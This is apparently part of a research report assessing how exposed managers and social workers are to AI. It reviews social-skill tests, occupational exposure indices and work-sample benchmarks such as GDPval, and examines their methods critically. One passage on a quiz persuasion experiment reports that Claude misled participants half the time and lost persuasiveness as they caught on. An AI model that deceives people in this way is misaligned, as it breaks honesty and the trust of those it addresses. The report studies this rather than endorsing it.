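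The strongest general-purpose model scored 40.9 on video, and a small open model the team had trained for the purpose scored 44.0. Individual trained raters averaged 38.9 on a sample of the same clips. Ravi and colleagues decline to rank people against models on these scores, because the reference pools several raters' judgments, so a single rater can score below a model. The raters who made the reference could also see the surrounding conversation, while the people and models taking the test could not. But the scores are no evidence that people have a large advantage. Minsky warned that people's quick guesses about their own abilities deserve little trust, and this may apply to the feeling that one can spot a sceptical employee at a glance.

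### Words, attention and missing examples

Compared with people, models generally do better on written tests of social skill than on tests of live perception. They match or beat ordinary people at written judgments about feelings and at written persuasion, but they trail people by about 30 points at judging whether a parent and a child are attending to the same thing. However, models fail written questions about what someone can see, and they do as well as people at telling friends from strangers by voice.

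The models' weakness may be better described as trouble keeping track of who is attending to what. That would cover the written tasks about another person's viewpoint, the glances between parent and child, and the speaker who turns to somebody else. *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) gives a related example, predicting whether someone is about to interact with a robot. People who saw only body movements beat every model trained on the same data, and general models did poorly at combining timing, position and social cues.

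Moravec's paradox fits this part of the evidence well, since following another person's gaze takes people no effort and is probably a far older ability than giving advice about a tearful colleague. The paradox does not fit social interaction as a whole, because models can now do much of the social interaction that Moravec expected to be among the last abilities automated. It also fails within each kind of task. In the written tests, questions that were hard for people were also hard for models. The same was true of the clips of friends and strangers, where the correlation between people's and models' accuracy was 0.56 for sound and 0.34 for video. Software and arithmetic showed the same pattern earlier, with the paradox appearing only between kinds of task.

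Training data explains the split about as well as evolution does. The internet has a great deal of advice about feelings but very few videos annotated with who looked at whom. Adding a modest number of examples improves scores, as this explanation predicts. Du and colleagues trained four small models on about 28,000 questions, and their scores on the main tasks rose by 25 to 31 percentage points. One went from 38% to 63%, nearly level with Gemini 4 Argon. All four scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon on questions about how conversations change.

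According to *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), neural networks that are good at other visual tasks still have trouble recognizing social interactions, but most of them improve when they also receive simple information about how bodies are positioned in space.

The model that gained 25 points overall from training on examples gained only about 6 at matching a remark to the person who made it, and stayed more than 30 points behind Gemini on those tasks. Huynh and colleagues trained three sizes of one model on 485 clips to describe scenes of parents and children. The middle one roughly doubled the share of details it got right, from 11% to 23%, but the largest, which had started at 24%, did not improve. The researchers conclude that the vocabulary is easy to teach but the deeper failures of perception remain. So a lack of examples explains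 a good part of the gap, but Erdil may still be right that evolution gave people better methods of learning some of these skills.

The split between the social skills that models have and those they lack offers managers little protection from automation. A growing part of managers' contact with staff is in writing, where models are strongest. The rest is often by video, and a person sitting still in front of a camera is easier for a model to follow than a toddler moving around a kitchen. Social workers who visit families rely more on the skills that models lack. Those who advise clients by telephone are closer to managers, and neither the evolutionary age of the skill nor a lack of training examples would keep a model from doing much of their talking.

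But all of these tests are short, using scenes of a few sentences, clips of twelve or twenty seconds, or a single chat, and the judge or persuader always starts with a stranger. The quiz experiment gives a hint of what happens over a longer time. Claude became less persuasive from one question to the next, while the human persuaders did not. Since Claude was misleading people half of the time, they may have caught on, and an honest model might have kept their trust. A social worker who has visited a mother every week for six months can compare her silence today with her earlier silences, but these tests give neither people nor models that kind of history.

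## How studies rate the exposure of managers and social workers

Test scores alone are not enough to forecast what will happen to a job, because each job mixes skills in different proportions. Economists therefore use exposure indices, which average ratings of an occupation's O\*NET tasks and usually count core tasks twice. The indices differ mainly in how they rate tasks, and their results vary widely. One ranks social workers and most managers among the least exposed workers in the economy, another rates social workers as much more exposed than managers, and a third ranks management as the most exposed.

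### Could a machine do the whole job?

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013; journal version 2017), whose index restarted the debate about automation, rated whole occupations instead of tasks. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to read the O\*NET descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They marked each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and 0 if not. Chief executives, managers of social services, and marriage and family therapists all got a 0. Social workers were not among the 70.

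Frey and Osborne used a statistical classifier to extend their 70 labels to the other 632 occupations. They had concluded that three bottlenecks would hold machines back for a decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in untidy places, creative intelligence, and social intelligence, meaning skills such as negotiation, persuasion and care. They represented these bottlenecks with nine O\*NET ratings, four of which concern social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others). The classifier learned how the 70 labels varied with the nine ratings, then gave all 702 occupations a probability of computerisation.

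| Occupation | Probability | Rank (1 = safest of 702) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health and substance abuse social workers | 0.0031 | 4 |
| Healthcare social workers | 0.0035 | 8 |
| Human resources managers | 0.0055 | 28 |
| Social and community service managers | 0.0067 | 33 |
| Chief executives | 0.015 | 70 |
| Child, family and school social workers | 0.028 | 102 |
| General and operations managers | 0.16 | 195 |
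| Administrative services managers | 0.73 | 401 |
| Property and real estate managers | 0.81 | 446 |

Frey and Osborne count any probability below 0.3 as low risk, which includes all the social workers and most of the managers. They explain the managers' scores by tasks that require social intelligence, such as conferring with board members and negotiating contracts. They also suggest reading the probabilities as a rough timeline. Transport, production and office support would be automated first, then automation would slow down until engineers overcame the creative and social bottlenecks, allowing a second wave. Moravec's map has the same order, with social interaction among the last abilities that machines reach.

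Managers' scores vary much more than social workers' scores. Administrative services managers and human resources managers, for example, score at opposite ends of the scale. Clerical jobs related to social work also score high, such as interviewers who check whether people qualify for government programmes, at 0.70.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored almost 0.9 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. This is good evidence that their labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but no evidence that the labels correctly predicted which jobs would be automated. The nine ratings came from the theory of bottlenecks, so the finding that social workers are safe mostly restates the assumption that social intelligence is hard to automate.

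The figures are also more precise than 70 yes-or-no judgments can support. They imply that a child protection worker is nine times as likely to lose the job to a machine as a mental health social worker, which is strange, because the child protection worker has to enter other people's homes. None of the nine ratings measures this, except perhaps the one about cramped work spaces.

### Could a model halve the time?

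*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses a less demanding test. A task counts as directly exposed if access to a chatbot would cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. It counts as indirectly exposed if the same saving would require additional software built around the model. All other tasks are unexposed. The paper uses these labels to calculate three scores for each occupation. α is the share of tasks that are directly exposed, β adds half the share that are indirectly exposed, and ζ adds all of it.

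Both people and GPT-4 rated exposure. By the human ratings, the average occupation had an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46, so about 70% of this exposure depended on software that had not yet been built. The human raters were mostly contractors who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that these raters did not come from a wide range of occupations. For much of the rating, they did not know whose work they were rating, because they rated general activities that several occupations share. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier counting out banknotes and an online merchant working entirely at a keyboard.

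Eloundou and colleagues also describe three kinds of work that raters found hard to rate, two of which together fill most of a manager's or social worker's week. One is work such as meetings and negotiations, where a model could in theory help but several people would have to change their habits. The other is work where a rule or custom calls for human judgment or empathy, such as making decisions and counselling.

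Such doubts can change a score substantially. Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which two are directly exposed, two are indirectly exposed, two are unexposed, and four are conversations whose exposure is disputed. If the raters decide that custom prevents a machine from holding those conversations, β is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If they consider only whether a chatbot could halve the time the conversations take, β is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The average for all occupations is 0.3, while a score of 0.7 would put the job close to the writers and translators at the top of the list.

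The paper's short lists of the most exposed occupations include no social workers or general managers, though financial managers appear in a list of the occupations whose scores varied most. The closest it comes to rating either job is an analysis of which skills go with exposure. Holding other basic skills constant, β was higher in occupations where writing, active listening and speaking matter more. It was lower where critical thinking or monitoring (O\*NET's term for keeping track of how people or organisations perform) matters more. On this index, then, a job is not less exposed because it consists of listening and talking. If anything, supervision and judgment go with lower exposure. But the analysis covers hundreds of occupations at once, and managers and social workers both need all of these skills, so it doesn't show how exposed either job is.

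### What do people already ask a chatbot to do?

Raters can overlook uses that people discover for themselves and imagine uses that nobody wants. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) therefore combines estimates of what models could do with data on what people use them for. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) relies more heavily on use. It analyzes 200,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, between January and September 2024. A model matched each conversation to O\*NET's list of 332 work activities, once for the user's goal and once for what the chatbot did. For example, when someone asks for an explanation of a letter about benefits, the user is getting information and the chatbot is explaining it.

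An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use, or about 50 conversations in 100,000. Its contribution is its importance in the occupation, multiplied by the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task and by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity carries a tenth of an occupation's weight and the two shares are 80% and 50%, it adds 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. The published score is the average of a total for users' goals and a total for the chatbot's actions, and the second total leaves out physical tasks.

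| Occupational group | Score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers (the highest) | 0.38 |
| Counselors, social workers and related | 0.25 |
| Office and administrative support supervisors | 0.25 |
| Advertising, marketing, public relations and sales managers | 0.18 |
| Operations specialties managers | 0.14 |
| Other management occupations | 0.14 |
| Top executives | 0.11 |
| Forest and conservation workers (the lowest) | 0.03 |

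Social workers score more than twice as high as top executives, a group that includes general and operations managers in the official classification. This reverses the order that Erdil's theory suggests, probably because Copilot's users mostly wanted to learn, communicate or get help with writing, and Copilot performed best at communicating, explaining and writing. Counselors and social workers do a lot of that work. Directing a department or approving a budget presumably comes up less often in a free public chatbot, and an activity that misses the threshold adds nothing to the score, however well a model could do it.

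Baggage porters and bellhops score 0.30, slightly more than computer occupations at 0.29, perhaps because bellhops answer guests' questions. A chatbot also answers questions, but it does not carry bags. Likewise, the score of 0.25 for social workers, a group that also includes probation officers and health educators, means that chatbots do things that resemble part of their work. It does not mean that social workers use chatbots or that a chatbot could replace them.

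The matching was rough. When people and the model labelled the same conversations, their agreement was 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two people agreed only slightly more, at 0.51. Tomlinson and colleagues say that models have improved greatly since 2024. Managers may also have avoided using a consumer chatbot for work that involves company data, which would make their scores too low.

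### An index that starts from Moravec's paradox

Schaal tried to build an index that would not go out of date with each new model. It rates tasks on four features that theory links to automation, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked what a model could speed up. The first feature is performance variance, which Erdil uses as a sign of how little evolution has shaped a skill. Three models rated the roughly 19,000 O\*NET tasks on each feature from 0 to 2, where 2 always means easiest to automate.

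| Feature | A 2 means | A 0 means |
|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | Trained workers differ widely in how well they do the task | Trained workers do it about equally well |
| Tacit knowledge | Beginners can do it by following clear procedures | It takes long training and years of experience |
| Data abundance | Many examples exist online | Hardly any examples exist online |
| Algorithmic gap | A worker can do it on a screen, with little need for social understanding | It takes hands, several senses or complex social and emotional processing |

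The tacit knowledge column can easily mislead, because a high score means that a task needs little tacit knowledge.

Each task's score is the plain average of its four ratings, and the occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counted twice:

E = Σ wᵢ × (PVᵢ + TKᵢ + DAᵢ + AGᵢ) / 4 ÷ Σ wᵢ

PV, TK, DA and AG are the four ratings of task i, in the order of the table, and w is 2 for a core task and 1 for any other. For example, an invented occupation might have one core task, rated 2, 1, 2, 1, and one minor task, rated 0, 0, 1, 1. The core task averages 1.5 and the minor one 0.5, so the occupation scores (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 1.17. Without the double weight it would score 1.0.

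Schaal sorted the occupations into ten broad categories. Management was the most exposed, followed by STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and a separate category for sciences. Maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least exposed. The paper names only those six, so community and social service was either one of the middle four or not a category of its own. Either way, it ranks below management, unless Schaal counted it in one of the named categories, which seems unlikely.

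These ratings give less support than they appear to for the forecast that AI will reach management early, with social work some way behind, because the instructions that Schaal gave the three models largely determine the result. The paper reproduces the instructions in full, and they include a worked example for each rating. The example of a middling algorithmic gap is a general manager's task, directing and coordinating the departments that make, price and sell a company's products. It gets a 1 because it takes some social skill, "but not the main part of the task." None of the examples comes from social work or counselling, but a model following the instructions would have to give counselling a 0, because they list complex social and emotional processing as a reason for that rating.

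Much of the disagreement between Erdil and Arvind Narayanan is about whether social skill is the main part of coordinating departments. Narayanan thinks people underestimate how hard it would be for AI to run a company. Schaal's raters did not consider whether social skill is the main part, because their instructions specified the answer.

The same instructions define tacit knowledge by whether a task takes training, education and seniority, a definition Polanyi might not have recognised. Picking out an acquaintance in a crowd, a standard example of knowing more than one can tell, takes none of these, so it would get a 2, the most automatable score. The scale comes closer to measuring how senior a worker has to be, so senior managers and experienced social workers should both get low scores, meaning their work is rated as less automatable.

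One of the examples fits social work well, though it wasn't written with that in mind. Inspecting a venue for an event gets a 0 because the inspector needs experience to know where to look and the venue's owners may try to hide problems. A social worker visiting a family under investigation faces similar difficulties, with far more at stake.

### Tacit knowledge and wages

Schaal reports a positive relationship between tacit knowledge and wages in the abstract, but later in the paper, tacit knowledge is the only one of the four factors with a negative relationship to wages. The reversed scale probably explains part of this discrepancy. Jobs that need more tacit knowledge get lower scores, so if well-paid jobs need more of it, the scores fall as wages rise.

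This does not resolve the problem with a third passage, in which Schaal takes the positive relationship to be consistent with highly educated jobs being among the first to be automated. If those jobs need the most tacit knowledge, that is a reason to expect them to be automated later. The index does rank well-paid jobs high overall, but because of the other three ratings and despite the tacit knowledge rating.

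The conflict matters for the ranking because a manager's job probably gets high ratings on some features and low ones on tacit knowledge, so its score depends on how the features are weighted. Suppose the models rated a planning task in management 2, 0, 1, 1 and a counselling task in social work 1, 1, 1, 0, where the second rating is for tacit knowledge. (These ratings are invented too.) Planning averages 1.0 and counselling 0.75. If tacit knowledge counted double, both would average 0.8. Schaal acknowledges that other weights were possible and had no strong reason for choosing equal ones.

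### How independent the raters were

Schaal calls the index a faithful implementation of Erdil's theory and finds it highly consistent with Erdil's four predictions, including the one about management. This is unsurprising, because the models were instructed to rate tasks by the rule that a wide gap between workers suggests evolution has not optimised people for a task, which may make the task easier to systematise. The agreement shows that the models can apply the theory to a long list of tasks, but it is no evidence that the theory is true.

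Schaal recognises part of the problem and suggests that the worked examples may have anchored the models, for instance by using software debugging to illustrate abundant data. But the objection would apply even with neutral examples, because nobody measured how much managers or social workers differ in performance. The models estimated it, presumably from the same books and articles that persuaded people that some executives are ten times better than others.

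OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rated nearly all of the tasks, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rated only about 60%. Schaal kept tasks that at least two models had rated. Gemini's ratings correlated 0.60 with o4-mini's and 0.71 with Claude's, compared with 0.81 between those two. Gemini seems to have rated jobs partly by their names, because it gave high scores to almost anything with "technician" in the title, and pharmacy technicians ended up among the five most exposed occupations in the index. Occupations' scores can also differ because of which tasks Gemini rated. If the other two models rate a task 1 and Gemini rates it 2, the average is 1.33, but if Gemini skips the task, the average is 1.0. Errors of this kind should partly cancel out in a large category like management, but they may not in one as small as social work.

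To support the scores, Schaal reports a correlation of 0.72 with the index of Eloundou and colleagues, which used completely different instructions. This makes it unlikely that the scores are noise. But the two indices share much of their method. Both use the O\*NET task descriptions, give core tasks double weight, and have a model read each description and pick one of three levels. The correlation also leaves almost half of the variation unshared (0.72² is 0.52).

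Tomlinson and colleagues report a similar correlation with Eloundou's index, 0.73. It is tempting to conclude that all three must roughly agree, but that does not follow. If one index correlates 0.72 with a second, and a third correlates 0.73 with that second one, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as

0.72 × 0.73 − √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.73²)) ≈ 0.05

or as high as almost 1. (Tomlinson and colleagues weighted occupations by how many people work in them, so this is approximate.) The two indices could therefore both look well validated and still have next to nothing in common. For managers and social workers, they do seem to point in opposite directions.

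### Why the newer indices reversed the older ones

Schaal's scores do not rise with the older indices. With the other measures held constant, an occupation that Frey and Osborne considered certain to be automated scores 0.16 lower on Schaal's scale of 0 to 2 than one they considered completely safe. Eloundou and colleagues also found a small negative relationship between their scores and Frey and Osborne's. The reversal is clearer in the five occupations that Eloundou's human raters found most exposed.

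| Occupation | Exposure (β) by Eloundou's human raters | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survey researchers | 84% | 0.23 |
| Writers and authors | 83% | 0.038 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 0.38 |
| Public relations specialists | 81% | 0.18 |
| Animal scientists | 78% | 0.061 |

Part of the explanation is that the technology changed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne pointed out that computers struggled with social tasks even when these were reduced to plain text, and that no program had convinced the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, that it was human. They also thought that engineers could not state our creative values clearly enough for a program to follow them. Later models learned social skills and creative values from examples, which Autor had described as a way around Polanyi's paradox.

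In *Rethinking Automation Risk* (2026), Broady, Dunson and Barr argue that all three bottlenecks have narrowed. Their evidence for the creative one includes an experiment in which people found jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 at least as funny as jokes by people. They write that many of the jobs now most exposed, in writing, programming, sales and customer service, had looked relatively safe to Frey and Osborne. That is true of writers and of software developers, who had a 0.042 probability of automation, but not of sales in general, because Frey and Osborne put retail salespeople at 0.92 and customer service representatives at 0.55.

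The studies also asked different questions, which probably accounts for as much of the reversal as the technology does. Frey and Osborne asked about any computer-controlled equipment, including robots and driverless vehicles, so roofers and taxi drivers scored about 0.9. Eloundou and colleagues asked about models that produce text and code, which cannot do manual work such as roofing. Some of the reversal therefore comes from this difference in how the studies treat manual work, rather than from a change of opinion.

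Frey and Osborne also asked whether a machine could do all of a job, while the newer indices measure how much of it a model could do or help with. A model might halve the time a general manager spends on most tasks and still be unable to replace the manager, because somebody has to answer to the board. Frey and Osborne's probability of 0.16 could therefore be right even if general managers belong at the top of Schaal's list.

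The reversal is only partial, because both generations of index give high scores to clerical work with text. Frey and Osborne put proofreaders at 0.84 and correspondence clerks at 0.86, and GPT-4 rated more than 95% of the tasks in both jobs as exposed. Scores rose mostly for people who write, translate or analyse, and fell mostly for people who work with their hands.

Moravec's paradox would have predicted much of this ranking, since reasoning and writing are now rated as more exposed than manual work. But Frey and Osborne's opposite ranking was also based on the paradox, in that they treated perception, dexterity and social skill as hard for machines. They were wrong mainly about creativity and written conversation. Dexterity still protects workers in the new indices, while the protection from social skill varies by index.

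### Why they rank the two occupations differently

| Index | What it measures | Managers | Social workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Chance that machines could do the whole job | Mostly low, but from 0.003 to 0.81 | Very low, 0.003 to 0.028 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Overlap with what a chatbot did successfully in 2024 | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.25, together with counselors |
| Schaal | Features that theory links to automation | Highest of ten categories | Not among the top three or bottom three |

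The three indices differ mostly in how they score work that involves talking to people. Frey and Osborne treat it as protection against automation, and give more protection to jobs that involve caring for others. Tomlinson and colleagues count much of it as providing and explaining information, which a chatbot does well, so it raises a job's score. Schaal's instructions protect a job only where social understanding is central, and they don't count a manager's coordinating work as protected. Each index starts from a different answer to whether social interaction is hard for machines, so we can't use them to test Moravec's claim that it is among the hardest abilities to automate.

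The tests of social skill in earlier studies suggest that none of the three is quite right. A conversation's exposure seems to depend on whether it happens in writing or in person. An index could reflect this only if its raters knew how the worker does each task, and an O\*NET task description usually leaves that out. For example, "Counsel clients" covers both counseling by online chat and counseling in a family's kitchen. Exposure may therefore differ more between workers in the same occupation than between the average manager and the average social worker, and an index that gives each occupation one score cannot show this.

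## How models perform on samples of managers' and social workers' work

The exposure indices mostly rate descriptions of work. Two large studies tested models more directly, by giving them samples of the work and having people who do the job grade the results. Both studies included managers and social workers. Models now do much of the written work in both jobs well, with little difference between the two.

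### Blind comparisons with professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test for OpenAI from the work of 44 occupations. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

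Another professional from the same occupation grades the model's work by reading the request and files, then ranking two or more unlabelled products, one of them made by the person who wrote the task. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the model's work at least as good as the professional's. Human graders compared products for 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation, and OpenAI published the requests and reference files for these.

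OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) covers five kinds of first-line supervisor and seven kinds of manager, including general and operations managers, financial managers and sales managers. Its only social work occupation is child, family and school social workers. Of the 220 public tasks, 60 come from people who manage or supervise others and five come from social workers.

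Social workers may have been included in the test partly because of conversations that it doesn't cover. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, as involving no physical or manual work. A conversation with a family presumably counts as non-physical, but Patwardhan and colleagues left communication between people out of the tasks they collected.

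### Scores since 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate in the first round, in September 2025, at 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a model as good as the professionals would score above 50% if any comparisons were ties. If a fifth were ties, it would score 60%. So Claude Opus 4.1 was below the professionals' level however many ties there were. GPT-5.5 was above it unless at least about 70% of its comparisons were ties, which seems unlikely.

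The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. When two graders compared the same pair of products, their agreement was only 71%, on a measure where chance would give about 50%. The grades probably also partly reflected taste in things like layout and style, on which Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well.

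Newer scores compare models with each other rather than with human professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (July 2026) reports Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for a version of the test called GDPval-AA. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, so by the standard Elo formula Sol would be expected to win about 81% of comparisons between the two. Claude Fable 5 scored slightly higher than Sol, at 1,760. These ratings show that models kept improving after April, but they don't measure by how much models outperform professionals.

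*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model it released in September, gives no GDPval score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the model on GDPval tasks and counted 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5. The lower count is a sign of efficiency, but it doesn't measure the quality of the result.

A high win-or-tie rate also doesn't mean the work is free of faults. GPT-5.5 scored only 31.3% on management consulting tasks that OpenAI uses internally, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.2%. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional jobs from 55 fields, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. These tests presumably check an answer against fixed requirements, whereas GDPval compares it with one professional's work. Professionals might miss some of those requirements too.

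### Managers and social workers compared

GDPval is too small to show which of the two jobs models do better. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model do every task three times and three people grade each attempt. The five social work tasks therefore give 45 comparisons per model. If the true rate were 50% and all 45 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. But the nine comparisons of each task tend to have the same result. If they always did, there would in effect be only five results, and the margin would be 44 points.

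Results for whole sectors are a little more reliable. The strongest models in the first round came close to the professionals' level in government, retail and wholesale trade. The government sector includes social workers, administrative services managers and police supervisors, and retail includes general and operations managers. Models therefore did comparatively well in the sectors that contain both jobs, but these results do not show how well they did in each occupation.

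*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has far more data. The MIT team started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and kept those that GPT-4 judged a worker could do in over 10% less time with a text-only model. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of these tasks, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers to the same example. The team did not tell them that AI had written the answers.

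Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A 7 means the manager could use the answer without edits and it just meets the requirements. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better. In the July 2026 version, with 60,845 ratings, 60.0% of answers got at least a 7, 49.7% got at least an 8, and 27.0% got a 9.

| | Management | Community and social service | Legal | All 22 job families |
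|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed GPT-4's screen | 91% | 83% | 85% | 63% |
| Ratings | 6,510 | 2,015 | 600 | 60,845 |
| Answers usable without edits | 56.0% | 61.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Average time the task takes people | 16.8 hours | 11.2 hours | 10.1 hours | 10.6 hours |

Models did slightly better on social service tasks than on management tasks. The gap is probably not just chance, but it has shrunk from 9.5 points to 5.5 as data came in. In the first version of the study, which had about 17,000 ratings, Mertens and colleagues found success rates of 62.2% for community and social service and 52.7% for management. About one point of the current gap comes from the management tasks being longer, based on the study's estimate of how success falls with length.

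The screen also removed a larger share of community and social service tasks (17%) than of management tasks (9%). If models failed every removed task, they could do about 51% of all tasks in each job family without edits (0.91 × 56.0% for management and 0.83 × 61.5% for community and social service). This calculation is crude, because it counts every task equally and models may be able to do parts of some removed tasks, but it suggests that the small lead for social service comes from which tasks the study kept.

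These figures are averages over models that are now old, many of them small. Among the strongest models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The odds of success rose by about half each year. At that pace, the success rate would be about 80% by December 2026. Mertens and colleagues project 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task, and regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

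### Which job families do worst

Management is among the job families with the lowest success rates. Legal work has the lowest, followed by the sciences, engineering, business and finance, and computer work, all at about 55%. Success rates are highest on the written tasks of people who mostly work with their hands, such as mechanics and other repairers (69.0%) and construction workers (68.4%).

The pattern fits the tests of software and social skill, which showed that within one kind of task, here writing, models tend to do worse on what people find harder. The bold version of Moravec's paradox would predict that models do better on legal analysis than on a repairer's paperwork, since legal analysis is presumably harder for people. Some of the difference may come from the raters, though, because lawyers judge text all day and may be harder to please than roofers, who seldom have to.

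This list also does not show the order in which AI will automate jobs. It puts mechanics ahead of programmers, although the screen removed 71% of the tasks in installation, maintenance and repair and only 6% of those in computer work. Likewise, the 61.5% and 56.0% do not mean that AI will automate social work before management.

### A weekend roster

In one management task from the study, raters judged schedules for all the staff of a 150-room hotel from Friday to Sunday, with 92% of the rooms full and at most 760 hours of labour. There are 14 housekeepers, but two have called in sick for Saturday and a trainee must work alongside somebody else. Clean linen won't arrive until ten on Saturday morning, there is a wedding that evening, and one of the guest lifts is out of order. Nobody may work more than ten hours at a stretch or start again within twelve hours of finishing.

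The answer that a rater judged bad lists shifts by headcount, such as six housekeepers from eight to six, and asserts that the schedule obeys the rules without showing that it does. Its shifts total about 400 hours, which is within the budget. But on Saturday it puts all five front-desk workers on ordinary shifts, then adds two people in the lobby for the wedding without saying who they are. It also schedules only eight of the fourteen housekeepers on the two days when nobody is sick.

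The good answer names about half of the staff and shows each shift, its hours and its main duties. The hours add up to 514, as the answer states, and everyone it names gets the twelve hours of rest. It pairs the trainee with the same experienced colleague all weekend, and has the housekeepers start with the rooms of guests who are staying on, so that they need less linen before the delivery. A manager could use this schedule as a starting point.

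Every explanation of the paradox predicts this kind of success. The task includes all the information a manager would have had to find out, such as who is sick and when the linen is coming. A real manager would still have to persuade someone to work late on Saturday and deal with the person who thinks the schedule is unfair.

### Longer tasks

Mertens and colleagues use the same kind of curve as METR to relate success to the time that a task takes people:

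log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

The symbols mean much the same as in METR's formula, but p is the chance that a rater finds the answer usable without edits, and β is the change in the log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. For management, β is −0.28. At the average success rate of 56.0%, the odds are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Making a task ten times as long multiplies the odds by e^−0.28, or 0.76, which gives 0.96 and a success rate of 49%. For social service tasks, β is −0.24, so the same increase in length lowers the success rate from 61.5% to about 56%.

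The same fit to METR's software tasks gives a slope of −1.08. If management tasks had that slope, the rate would fall from 56% to 30%. Mertens and colleagues call METR's pattern a crashing wave, because better models suddenly succeed at tasks of a length that earlier models failed. They call their own pattern a rising tide, because better models improve by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

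Mertens and colleagues checked several technical explanations for the difference. METR has many very short tasks, but leaving those out changes its slope only to −0.99. People may misreport how long a task takes, which would flatten the curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. The curves for individual models are not much steeper than the curve for all models combined. The team concludes that the tasks probably differ. In software, a long task is often a chain of steps in which one mistake spoils the result, whereas a report with one weak paragraph may still be usable.

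Another possible reason is that every answer in the study is short. In one example, a training specialist has to design a nine-month programme that prepares hourly workers at a factory company for promotion, with a budget of $150,000, a unionized workforce and two sites. The task's stated length is a week, which is how long the real job takes, but a model answers in a page or two and the rater grades only that outline. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper. That is right if raters notice the missing detail. If they accept a sensible outline, long tasks are hardly harder than short ones, and the curve comes out too flat.

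GDPval gives some support to this suspicion. The models had to produce the actual documents, and their win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Patwardhan and colleagues did not fit the same curve, so the two slopes are not directly comparable.

If the flat slope is real, how long a piece of written work takes people is a very poor guide to whether a model can do it. This is close to the weaker version of Moravec's paradox, that difficulty for people has little to do with difficulty for machines. It would also mean that a director's strategy paper is little harder to automate than a supervisor's memo, at least for the written part of the work.

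### What the samples leave out

Both studies leave out the social tasks that make up much of both jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude work that involves communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or access to information that identifies individuals. Excluding identifying information matters most for social workers, because their case files consist of it. The public tasks cover 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks, or 14%.

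The MIT study leaves out conversation less visibly. GPT-4 was told to give the lowest rating to tasks that require in-person interaction or know-how that is hard to put into words, but 83% of community and social service tasks still passed. The threshold was low enough that a counselling task could pass if help with the notes after an hour's session saved seven minutes. The example for that task can then cover only what a model can write. GPT-5 also had to reject any example that required something other than text or relied on information that was not in the prompt.

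As an invented example, suppose a prompt describes in 150 words the family of a boy who has stopped going to school, and asks for a plan for the first counseling meeting with his parents. A model could write a good plan, and an experienced social worker might rate it highly. But the rating would not show whether the model could carry out the plan with a father who answers every question with one word. The prompt also supplies facts that someone would have to get from the family in real life.

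Managers' samples lack the same kind of work, but this may matter less than it does for social workers. Many of managers' conversations are about things that already exist in writing, such as budgets, and more of them take place by e-mail. However, neither study includes negotiating with a supplier or telling an employee they won't be promoted. Managers' scores therefore cover the abstract and written tasks that Erdil had in mind, but provide little evidence about Narayanan's objection that running an organization depends on much else.

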